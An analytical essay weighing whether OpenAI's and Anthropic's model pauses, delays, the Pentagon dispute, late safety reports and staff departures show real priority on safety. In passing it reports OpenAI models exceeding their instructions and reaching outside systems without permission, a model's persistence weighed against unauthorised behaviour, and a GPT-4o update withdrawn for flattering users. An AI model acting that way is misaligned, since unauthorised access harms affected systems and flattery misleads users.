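Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic slowed or held back several models in 2026, with or without pressure from their boards. These decisions are better evidence of whether safety comes first than budgets or promises are. A growing company can hire safety researchers without taking anyone off its next model, and it can promise to stop at a distant threshold, then change that promise before reaching it. But a company that delays a model immediately starts losing ground to its rivals, unless they wait too.

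Delaying a frontier model's release can lose a company a lot of money. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, says that companies recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink (quoted in Willison, 2026). Ball was objecting to government control over releases, but a voluntary delay shortens the same period. Suppose a model will earn $100 million a week until a rival matches it in 20 weeks. If the company releases it six weeks late, it loses $600 million of a possible $2 billion. If the rival also waits six weeks, the company still gets its 20 weeks and loses very little.

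### Four tests

Suppose a delay would cost $500 million in sales. A company that values the extra safety at $800 million will accept the delay, and one that values it at $100 million won't, so an outsider can tell from the decision which kind of company it is. But if the company is short of chips, it might earn $450 million by using the chips freed by the delay to serve customers. The delay then costs only $50 million, and both kinds of company would choose it.

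An outsider can ask four things about any such decision:

1. **Cost.** What did the company give up?
2. **Other reasons.** Would it have done the same anyway, because it lacked chips, had to fix its security, wanted good publicity or had to obey a law?
3. **Confirmation.** Can anyone outside the company check what happened?
4. **Duration.** Did the company hold out until it had dealt with the problem?

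### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which its models had gone beyond their instructions and reached outside systems without permission.

The August pause consisted of several pauses. Right after the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided project by project what could restart. On 7 August, it said it couldn't rule out that its upcoming Astra model had "critical" cyber abilities, and it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

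OpenAI used those two weeks to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. When it described this work on 18 August, many Astra projects were still waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment projects first, a small but direct example of safety taking priority. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold while it looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller runs.

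OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

A company that cared only about money would have done some of this too. Any business whose systems had just been the source of a break-in would want to lock them down. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in its announcement it named the incident as one of two developments behind them. Its Preparedness Framework also required it to slow work on Astra until the safeguards were ready. OpenAI deserves some credit for keeping that promise, since other companies had loosened theirs. But California can now fine companies that break their own frameworks, so OpenAI also had a financial reason to keep it. The hold on the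 largest run is better evidence of concern for safety, because OpenAI was waiting for signs that the model would behave well, not just for stronger safeguards.

Outsiders have to take most of this on trust, but they could see when Astra came out. OpenAI had launched it as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The launch therefore came no more than five weeks after the warning. OpenAI may have met all its requirements in that time, but outsiders can't tell whether it did or cut the work short.

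Later in September OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models again. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", Beaumont reported. This condition is vaguer than August's, which required the Astra projects to move to systems with specified protections. Another pause so soon suggests that August's measures had not been enough, but also that OpenAI was willing to stop more than once.

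On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. AI executives were due at the White House the next day, where a show of caution could help the company. But OpenAI's annual developer conference was also the next day, which made it a particularly bad time to be without a new model.

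A shortage of chips might explain part of the September slowdown. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra's users were taking up so much capacity. At a staff meeting the same week, Altman discussed the possibility of OpenAI and rival companies pausing together. Pausing a training run frees chips for customers who are already paying. This explanation works less well for August, before Astra's launch had created that demand. It also fits poorly with OpenAI's new monitoring, which uses extra compute.

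Under a rule introduced with the monitoring system, OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false. This rule could eventually be more informative than either pause, because these small stoppages would happen without any announcement and so couldn't be motivated by publicity. Outsiders could learn from them only if OpenAI published how often they happen.

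In August Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios added that neither company was stopping.

### The model Anthropic held back for four months

Anthropic had already accepted a longer delay by then, though it didn't describe it fully until October. Dario Amodei revealed that the company had trained a Mythos-class model by February 2026 but kept it from the general public until June, when its safeguards against cyberattacks were ready. In the meantime, it let a small number of partners use the model to strengthen their defences. Tech Trenches' critical essay *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* puts the number at around 40 companies. The delay reduced the number of people who could misuse the model, but the essay notes that an unauthorised group got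 access on the day Anthropic announced the partner programme.

Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so in four months Anthropic may have given up much of its commercial lead. It gave up less of its research lead, because a company can keep using a model it doesn't sell. Limiting access also suits a company that lacks the chips to serve everyone. The partners can confirm that the model existed in April, but the February date comes only from Amodei.

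Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had published a list of nine complaints about Anthropic. According to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), the complaints included $500 billion of computing deals, Claude's growing role in its own development, and quiet changes to safety commitments. Calvin argued that Anthropic's staff would have condemned OpenAI for doing the same things. Amodei replied with his own list of nine costly decisions. Besides the Mythos delay, they included turning away companies under Chinese control, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026). That decision cost Anthropic revenue, but a company worried about Chinese competitors would have had reasons other than safety to make it.

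Nine examples picked by Anthropic's own chief executive can show that the company sometimes puts safety first, but not how often. Nine out of 12 such conflicts would be an impressive record, while nine out of 60 would be a poor one. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a choice in ways outsiders don't notice.

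### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next model in November. On 30 November Amodei announced that it would wait until January at the earliest, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him saying the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

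Anthropic took three other steps to slow down. It paused the general release of new frontier models. Rojas writes that the pause was to last until Anthropic had improved the filters that detect misuse. Eadicicco (2026) also reported the pause in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company also limited its staff's use of one frontier model until it had done more tests, and it adopted the 14-day wait before using a new model to improve its successors.

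The six-week delay uses up 46% of Anthropic's lead if the company is three months ahead of its nearest American rival, and about 12% if it is a year ahead of Chinese companies. If CA23 is right that Anthropic's lead is probably less than a month, the delay could put it behind. The real loss will be somewhat smaller, because Anthropic is continuing smaller research projects that Amodei expects to recover "some (but far from all)" of the time. If they recovered a third of it, Anthropic would lose four weeks, or 31% of a three-month lead.

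The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days. This is consistent with the six-week figure, because Anthropic's position against its rivals depends partly on when its next large model is ready, while the arrival of dangerous capabilities depends on all the research that continues in the meantime, at Anthropic and elsewhere. A delay can therefore hurt the company's competitive position and still barely postpone those capabilities. The six weeks are fairly good evidence that Anthropic put safety first in this decision, but very little evidence that it is doing enough.

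#### The 14-day wait

The 14-day wait attracted less attention than the delay, but it should slow development more if Anthropic keeps it up. Anthropic applies it to each model that "advances the frontier", according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Researchers can use the previous model during the wait. Suppose the new one would make their work 20% faster. In 14 days with the old model, they do what would have taken 11.7 days with the new one, so each wait sets them back 2.3 days, and these losses add up from one model to the next.

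In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The AI Futures Project's own estimates for the 14-day wait are lower, at two to four weeks, because they refer to earlier milestones. Amodei had written that pacing could greatly reduce the risk if it provided "even an extra year or two", but by Gould and Bostock's estimate Anthropic's 14-day rule would provide about a tenth of a year.

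Anthropic could also easily abandon the wait before its researchers use a new model. It calls the wait an experiment and decides for itself which models advance the frontier. Outsiders can't see when a researcher first uses a new model, though an embedded evaluator might.

#### Other explanations for the delay

The hold on releases did Anthropic little harm at first, because the company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it announced the hold. Anthropic had been releasing something new about once a month since September, so the hold becomes a real sacrifice only if it lasts well into December, and a bigger one if OpenAI and Google keep releasing models.

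Some readers also doubted that the pretraining delay was a sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation and would now spend its compute on post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if the company were using the announcement as cover. This is reasonable, since many employees must know when the run was due to start, and several people at Anthropic have criticised the company in public. A third commenter noted that Anthropic was also moving researchers to safety work, which it wouldn't need to do for show. But Anthropic was short of chips in the third quarter, so it probably had profitable uses for any chips the delay freed.

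On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded to OpenAI's loss figures by releasing Anthropic's own pretraining loss curve. OpenAI had suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on loss. The release partly answers Zarkesh's complaint that Anthropic had barely acknowledged OpenAI's disclosure. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. If Anthropic moved its chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning, the curve would show a pause while the models kept getting better. The curve also couldn't distinguish a run that was delayed until January from one that Anthropic had always planned for January.

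Anthropic may also have delayed training to improve its security, because the weights of a new frontier model are very valuable. However, pretraining takes weeks or months, and a half-trained model is worth much less to a thief. If theft had been Anthropic's only concern, it could have started in November and finished its defences while the model trained. The delay makes more sense if the company also wanted to improve its alignment methods first.

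The delay brought Anthropic good publicity. The Associated Press pointed out that Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its share sale on 19 November, 11 days before the announcement. The announcement came too late to raise the sale price, and the prospectus had made little of Anthropic's willingness to sacrifice revenue. But staff and founders still own many shares, and the price rose on the news. At most, the publicity theory explains why Amodei announced the delay so prominently, not why he chose something that could lose Anthropic nearly half of its lead when a smaller gesture would also have made headlines.

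The delay partly fits the critics' prediction that companies would hold back mainly when they were ahead, when rivals were slowing down or after an accident. Anthropic was at the forefront of the field, and OpenAI had paused its own training two months earlier. But Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and Lotz reports that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had told Fortune (2026) in early September that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

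### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better confirmed than any of the pauses, because the Pentagon did not want to make the company look good.

In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Its terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 27 February to agree. Hegseth threatened that if Amodei refused, he would use emergency powers to compel the company or declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, a label the government normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

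Amodei refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth applied the label. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said it contained similar limits, but critics thought those limits depended too much on what existing law already prohibited.

The lost contract was worth little more than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the time. The label was a much bigger threat, because companies that sell to the military might have had to stop using Claude in that work. Anthropic told a court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. In March a federal judge in California blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington left a separate version of the label in place while it considered the case.

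The dispute also benefited Anthropic. It briefly made Claude the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store, and it probably helped the company recruit people who dislike military work. But Amodei couldn't have counted on these benefits when he refused, and app downloads wouldn't have been a sensible reason to provoke the Pentagon. The company held its position, and in its July index the Future of Life Institute found both limits still in place.

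Critics had said it would count against their case if a company kept a promise that hurt its business after rivals had refused to match it. This example comes close, though OpenAI claimed to have matched the limits. It also concerns what customers may do with a model, rather than how fast a company builds the next one. Only one of the limits is plainly about safety in the sense used in this debate. Amodei argued that today's AI isn't reliable enough to control weapons without a person, but he objected to mass surveillance on civil liberties grounds.

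On 24 February, the day Hegseth met Amodei to deliver his ultimatum, Anthropic published the policy that dropped its general promise to pause building models. The company gave way to competition on that promise, but stood firm against its own government on how people use its models. Calling Anthropic simply principled or simply commercial ignores one of these decisions.

### When companies hurried

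The tests also apply to hurried releases, where a company gives up testing time or openness instead of money. The innocent explanation in these cases is that the company lost nothing important by moving fast.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time staff and outside groups had for safety tests of new models from months to days, according to eight people familiar with the process. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That may be true of tests that run thousands of questions through a model, but it is a weaker answer for tests in which a person has to work out how to get the most from the model. METR, which tested OpenAI's o3 model that month, said it had done so in a relatively short time. This supports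 the anonymous accounts, at least for outside testers.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model 22 days later. Google had promised governments that it would report on its models' abilities and risks, and 60 British politicians later accused it of breaking that promise. Google said it had tested the model before release and that the early version was experimental. But anyone could use that version, so calling it experimental did not reduce the risk.

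xAI took longer. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a safety report on 20 August, six weeks later. It had also missed its own May deadline for a finished safety framework, which it published on the same August day. Samuel Marks, the Anthropic researcher who later wrote about commercial pressure, called the launch reckless. He worked for a competitor, but anyone could check that there was no report. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities, so it may have neglected the reporting more than the testing.

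These delays are revealing because publishing on time would have required so little sacrifice. A company that won't give up four months of sales may still care a good deal about safety, but it is harder to say this of one that won't postpone a launch for a few days to finish a report. This doesn't apply if the report was late for a mundane reason, such as slow internal approval, but at xAI that would have to explain a six-week delay.

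Both companies later improved. Google published a safety report with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and xAI published one with Grok 4.1 the same month. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Publishing on time is therefore no longer much evidence that a company puts safety first, but publishing late is now stronger evidence that it doesn't.

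In a rare account of overruling its own testers, OpenAI said that it released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 even though some of them had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. It went ahead because the users who tried the update liked it, then began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered people too much. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been "the wrong call" and said it would let concerns like these block future launches even when the metrics are good. The testers' warning was vague, and nobody thought the model could cause a catastrophe. But the critics expect decisions like this from managers who fund what they can measure, and OpenAI had figures for users' approval but only the testers' impressions as evidence of a problem.

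### Before 2025

Companies were holding some models back and rushing others out long before the current argument. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, and released it in stages over the rest of the year, as Tech Trenches recounts. OpenAI had almost no sales to lose at the time. Anthropic had more at stake in 2022, when it chose not to release Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In an interview published by CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, Amodei said this had "real commercial consequences". Holding Claude back didn't prevent a race, which OpenAI started a little later.

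In 2023 Bloomberg reported that Google employees had urged the company not to launch its chatbot Bard, which one of them called "a pathological liar". Google launched it that March, four months after ChatGPT. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date, and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI acknowledged that the process had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

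This history makes it hard to argue that companies reliably put safety first until recently. Holding back models in 2026 put far more revenue at risk than holding back GPT-2 did, but the 2026 models were also far more frightening.

### The cases compared

| Case | Cost | Other reasons | Confirmation | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of training, and longer for some projects | Strong: a security breach and its own framework | Mostly OpenAI's word | Astra was out within five weeks |
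| OpenAI's September pause and release hold | Training time, and a new model for its conference | Some: scarce chips and a White House meeting | Only the missing release was visible | Until OpenAI felt confident, with no date |
| Anthropic holding back Mythos | Up to four months of sales | Some: scarce chips | Partners, from April | Until safeguards were ready in June |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks, nearly half of a three-month lead | Some: security, scarce chips and publicity | Anthropic's word | Until January or later |
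| Anthropic's hold on general releases | Little at first, more each week | Some: it had just released new models | Visible if no new model appears | Too early to tell |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | A few days of research per model | Few | Hard without someone inside | An experiment that Anthropic can end |
| Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms | A $200 million contract, with billions at risk | Weak: publicity and recruits | Strong: court records and a hostile opponent | Limits still in place in mid-2026 |
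| OpenAI's shorter tests, 2025 | Testing time | Partial: automated tests | Anonymous staff, and METR | Unclear |
| Google's late report, 2025 | 22 days without a safety report | Weak: the "experimental" label | Anyone could check | Google reported on time by November |
| xAI's late report, 2025 | Six weeks without a safety report | None that xAI gave | Anyone could check | xAI reported on time by November |
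| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, 2025 | Its testers' judgement | Users liked the model | OpenAI's own admission | Withdrawal began after three days |

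## What resignations and reorganisations show

OpenAI admitted to overruling its own testers over GPT-4o, but companies rarely make such admissions. Outsiders learn about most internal disagreements from people who leave. Some of these people describe things they saw, such as executives turning down a request for chips, and colleagues can confirm or deny those accounts. Others mainly predict that AI will end in disaster. Their predictions may be right, but they don't show how a company treats safety.

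| Who left | What they said they saw | What they feared | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Products came before safety, and his team ran short of compute | OpenAI wasn't taking human-level AI seriously enough | Sam Altman agreed there was more to do |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Pressure to set values aside, with no example | The world is "in peril" | It was grateful for his work, but he hadn't run all its safeguards |
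| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | A race with rivals, but no compromise on safety at Anthropic | Companies will cut corners, and AI could kill everyone | No immediate comment |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, by October 2026 | Launches came too fast for proper care | Fixing problems as they appear will fail with more capable AI | It pauses or holds back models when necessary |

### Evidence from people who left

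Leike led OpenAI's alignment work, so he knew what his team had asked for and what it got. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). His complaint about compute is the strongest part of his testimony, because former colleagues backed it up. Altman replied publicly that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do", a concession too vague to hold him to.

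Ilya Sutskever, who led the Superalignment team with Leike, left the same week. Unlike Leike, he said he was "confident" that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. But a polite farewell is poor evidence that someone was happy with a company's approach to safety, and Sutskever may have had more doubts about OpenAI than he let on. A month later he started a company that promised to build safe superintelligence without the distraction of selling other products first.

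Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over research on the risks of advanced AI. He said this had a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish such research. If he is right, counts of OpenAI's published safety research from that period leave out some of the work its staff did. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and thought rigorous debate about risk was crucial, but it didn't address his point about publishing.

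Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier models during his three and a half years there, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). That is an average of one launch every 15 weeks. He wrote in the Atlantic that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks is needed.

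Robinson mainly criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. He would rather AI companies worked like nuclear plants and busy airports, where overlapping safeguards stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He also thinks regulations and new laws won't be enough without a new science of controlling autonomous AI, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

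OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and it had indeed done both in the previous two months. But the August pause followed a breach, which is the pattern Robinson was criticising. The hold on GPT-6.1 Astra fits his account less well, because OpenAI's researchers raised concerns before the model came out. His testimony still deserves a lot of weight on whether staff had enough time, though he blamed the company's culture rather than a specific decision that others could check.

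Sharma's letter is harder to use as evidence. Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but he gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Tech Brew (2026) reported that he planned to study poetry and become "invisible". Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work, but that he had been neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. About two weeks after he left, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. Sharma didn't connect his departure to that change, and his remarks could apply to almost any ambitious organisation.

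The same week, the researcher Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it would label the ads and keep them from influencing answers. Hitzig worried that these promises wouldn't last once the company depended on ad revenue. Her worry resembles the critics' account of weakened safety promises, but it was about users' privacy and trust rather than catastrophic risk.

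Coxon's resignation reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), but it offers little evidence that Anthropic had neglected safety. Coxon had worked on training models, not on a safety team, and had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Critics hold the same theory, and his experience makes his view worth hearing, but he hadn't seen Anthropic cut corners himself.

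He was better placed to judge OpenAI, where he had spent most of the previous three years. Nolan reported him as saying that its staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". This was his judgement of his colleagues' attitudes, and they might disagree. Neither company commented immediately. Anthropic had recently promised to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

### Where the teams and their duties went

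Companies have also closed or merged several safety teams. If the staff leave or move to work outside safety, the company has cut its safety work, whatever it calls the change.

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team of about 20 people in May 2024 and folded its work into broader research, with mixed results. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of the staff who stayed could continue similar projects on other teams. But responsibility for alignment passed to John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, who left for Anthropic that August. Dispersing the team also removed the leaders who could complain that its promised compute hadn't arrived. Even if every researcher had stayed, they would have been somewhat less able to compete for resources.

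In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for human-level AI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving, partly to publish more freely, and the other members moved elsewhere in the company.

The Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI closed in February 2026, was less important to technical safety than its name suggests. OpenAI created it in September 2024 to help staff and the public understand the company's mission. It had six or seven members, according to the newsletter Platformer. Its leader, Josh Achiam, became OpenAI's chief futurist, and the others moved to different teams. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation. The change may have made the mission less prominent inside the company, but it didn't close an alignment research group.

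The July 2026 merger affected far more people. OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. The teams kept their work, but it is unclear whether they kept the independence to object to a launch.

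One encouraging sign is that OpenAI put GPT-6.1 Astra on hold less than three months after the merger, so safety staff could evidently still help to delay a model. But OpenAI was under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face breach, which gave executives more reason than usual to listen. A delay when scrutiny was lower and a rival's launch was approaching would be better evidence that the merger had done no harm.

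Meta moved risk assessment work from people to software. In May 2025 NPR reported, from internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of new features' risks to privacy and society. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep people on new and complicated ones, but the documents showed it was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. That October the New York Times reported that Meta was cutting more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation.

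Suppose a company has 100 reviewers who each assess 100 changes a year. If software takes over 9,000 of those 10,000 changes and the company keeps all its reviewers, each has only ten difficult cases and can spend ten times as long on each. If the company keeps only ten reviewers, they have no more time per case than before. Either way, if the software approves all 9,000 changes and 1% of them are dangerous, 90 dangerous changes a year will reach users without anyone having looked at them.

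Meta cut jobs after automating the reviews, so at least part of the benefit seems to have been lower staff costs. This is a better example of a company reducing human scrutiny than any of OpenAI's reorganisations. But the reviews mostly concerned Meta's apps, so the change is weak evidence of how carefully Meta tests its most capable models for catastrophic risks.

### How many would have left anyway

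People often leave technology companies. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. At OpenAI's retention rate, about 18% of staff would leave each year.

By Olson's rough count, OpenAI had about 200 full-time safety staff in March 2026. Around 36 of them would leave each year if they left at the same rate as everyone else. Newspapers report only a handful of resignations over safety each year, so these could all be part of normal turnover. The stories attract attention because of what the people leaving say, and would even if safety staff stayed longer than their colleagues.

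The departures from OpenAI in 2024 are harder to explain this way. Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 people had worked there on the long-term safety of very advanced AI, and that about 16 remained by late August. At OpenAI's normal turnover rate, about four of the 30 would have left in eight months, but about 14 did.

Kokotajlo was a critic, and his numbers were approximate. SignalFire's estimate covers a different group of staff over a different period. But the rate would be normal only if Kokotajlo had overstated the losses more than threefold, which seems unlikely because Goldman named eight of the people who had left, besides Leike and Sutskever.

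The many people who left this small group may not each have had a separate complaint about safety. Colleagues often follow a leader they like, and OpenAI's senior staff were leaving for other reasons too. Its chief technology officer, its chief research officer and another research executive all announced their departures on the same day that September. Kokotajlo thought his colleagues were "individually giving up" on OpenAI handling advanced AI responsibly, but admitted he couldn't speak for all of them.

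Nobody has published a comparable count for 2026. Chang (2026) reports in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that Heidecke left amid wider turnover among OpenAI's leaders as the company prepared to sell shares. Turnover among its safety staff could double without being noticed, because most of those who left would do so quietly.

#### From one safety team to another

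A resignation can also move safety work between companies without reducing it. Leike and Schulman, two of OpenAI's most experienced people, both left for Anthropic. Leike joined less than two weeks after he criticised OpenAI, and went on to help lead Anthropic's alignment research. Schulman said he was moving to focus on alignment.

Most of these moves were to Anthropic. SignalFire found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. This gives some independent support to Amodei's claim that recruits prefer a careful company. But the figure covers all engineers, who may have moved for better pay or a more promising product, and it predates Anthropic's decision to drop its pause promise. People also move from Anthropic to OpenAI, which hired Dylan Scandinaro in February 2026 to run its preparedness work.

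Concentrating safety researchers at one company could be bad for safety even if nobody leaves the field. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each have 50 researchers looking for flaws in their models, and 30 move from Birch to Alder. Those 30 will probably find fewer new flaws at Alder than they would have found at Birch, because Alder's first 50 have already caught the most obvious ones. Birch has only 20 people left to test a model that may be just as dangerous. Alder can share its methods, but it can't test Birch's unreleased model.

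Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, the more careful company, but thought it was still behaving irresponsibly and left. Benton also chose not to join a rival when he left Anthropic, and now tries to hold the companies to account from outside. Departures like theirs weaken the companies' case more than Leike's does, because the Race to the Top relies on worried staff having a better company to join.

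### Why leavers are an unusual sample

Public resignations are also a poor guide to how many people inside a company are worried. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each have 200 safety staff. At Alder, 20 of them think the company is reckless, and one in five of those resigns publicly. At Birch, 80 think so, but they would lose valuable shares by resigning publicly, so only one in 20 does. Each company has four public resignations, although four times as many people are worried at Birch.

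The silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is very weak evidence that they were satisfied, because until then the company asked leavers to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and said the shares he was giving up made up 85% of his family's net worth. After the news site Vox exposed the terms, OpenAI said it wouldn't enforce them. In July 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its own severance agreements had contained similar clauses, and said it was removing them.

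Shares can keep people quiet without any such agreement. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, which might benefit if Anthropic's reputation suffered, but he had criticised both companies. Giving up money is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

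Resignations will probably become harder to interpret now that Anthropic has gone public. Once employees can sell their shares, some will leave because they no longer need the job. Others who had stayed for the money will feel free to criticise the company. A wave of departures in 2027 could therefore result from the listing even if Anthropic had become more careful about safety.

The people who stay may also become less worried as a group. If 30 members of a 100-person team are alarmed and 15 of them leave, the alarmed share falls from 30% to 18% without anyone changing their mind. Kokotajlo also warned Goldman that the majority view and people's incentives shape what seems reasonable inside a company. He wasn't surprised that companies conclude it would be good for humanity if they won the race, since that conclusion is the one "that is incentivized". Zarkesh's account of Anthropic is similar.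 Contentment among the remaining staff is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

Dismissals may also keep people quiet. OpenAI dismissed three researchers and said it had found violations of its policies and a breach of trust, CBS News reported on 1 October 2026 in *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that all three had worked on safety and that OpenAI suspected them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In April 2024 OpenAI had also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, for an alleged leak. He said he had removed anything sensitive from a safety document before sharing it with outside researchers for feedback.

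Any company has to protect its secrets, and leaking technical details could itself be dangerous. Whether the 2026 dismissals should count against OpenAI depends on what the three shared. Most companies would have dismissed them for sharing a training method that a rival could copy, but the case for dismissal would be much weaker if they shared evidence that OpenAI had ignored a danger. Their former colleagues may not know which it was, and could decide that it is safest to tell outsiders nothing.

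### The people who stayed

Current employees usually have more to lose by criticising a company than people who have left. After Coxon resigned, his colleagues Hubinger and Marks publicly backed his warning. Nolan reported that Marks added, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff tend to own more shares, so one would expect them to be less concerned if money determined people's opinions.

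Skeptics reply that warnings about all-powerful AI make a company's products sound impressive. That might explain a vague remark about the end of the world, but it doesn't explain Marks's statement that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", because customers don't want to hear that a supplier can't reliably control what it sells. Staff could write this under their own names and apparently keep their jobs, which reflects well on Anthropic.

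The open letter of July 2026 shows that people outside safety teams share the concern. It had more than 1,300 signatories, about three and a half times the number of people Olson had found working full-time on safety at four companies. Unless her count was much too low, most signatories had other jobs. But they could want tools to slow AI development without believing that their own employers neglect safety, and signing alongside 1,300 others takes less courage than resigning.

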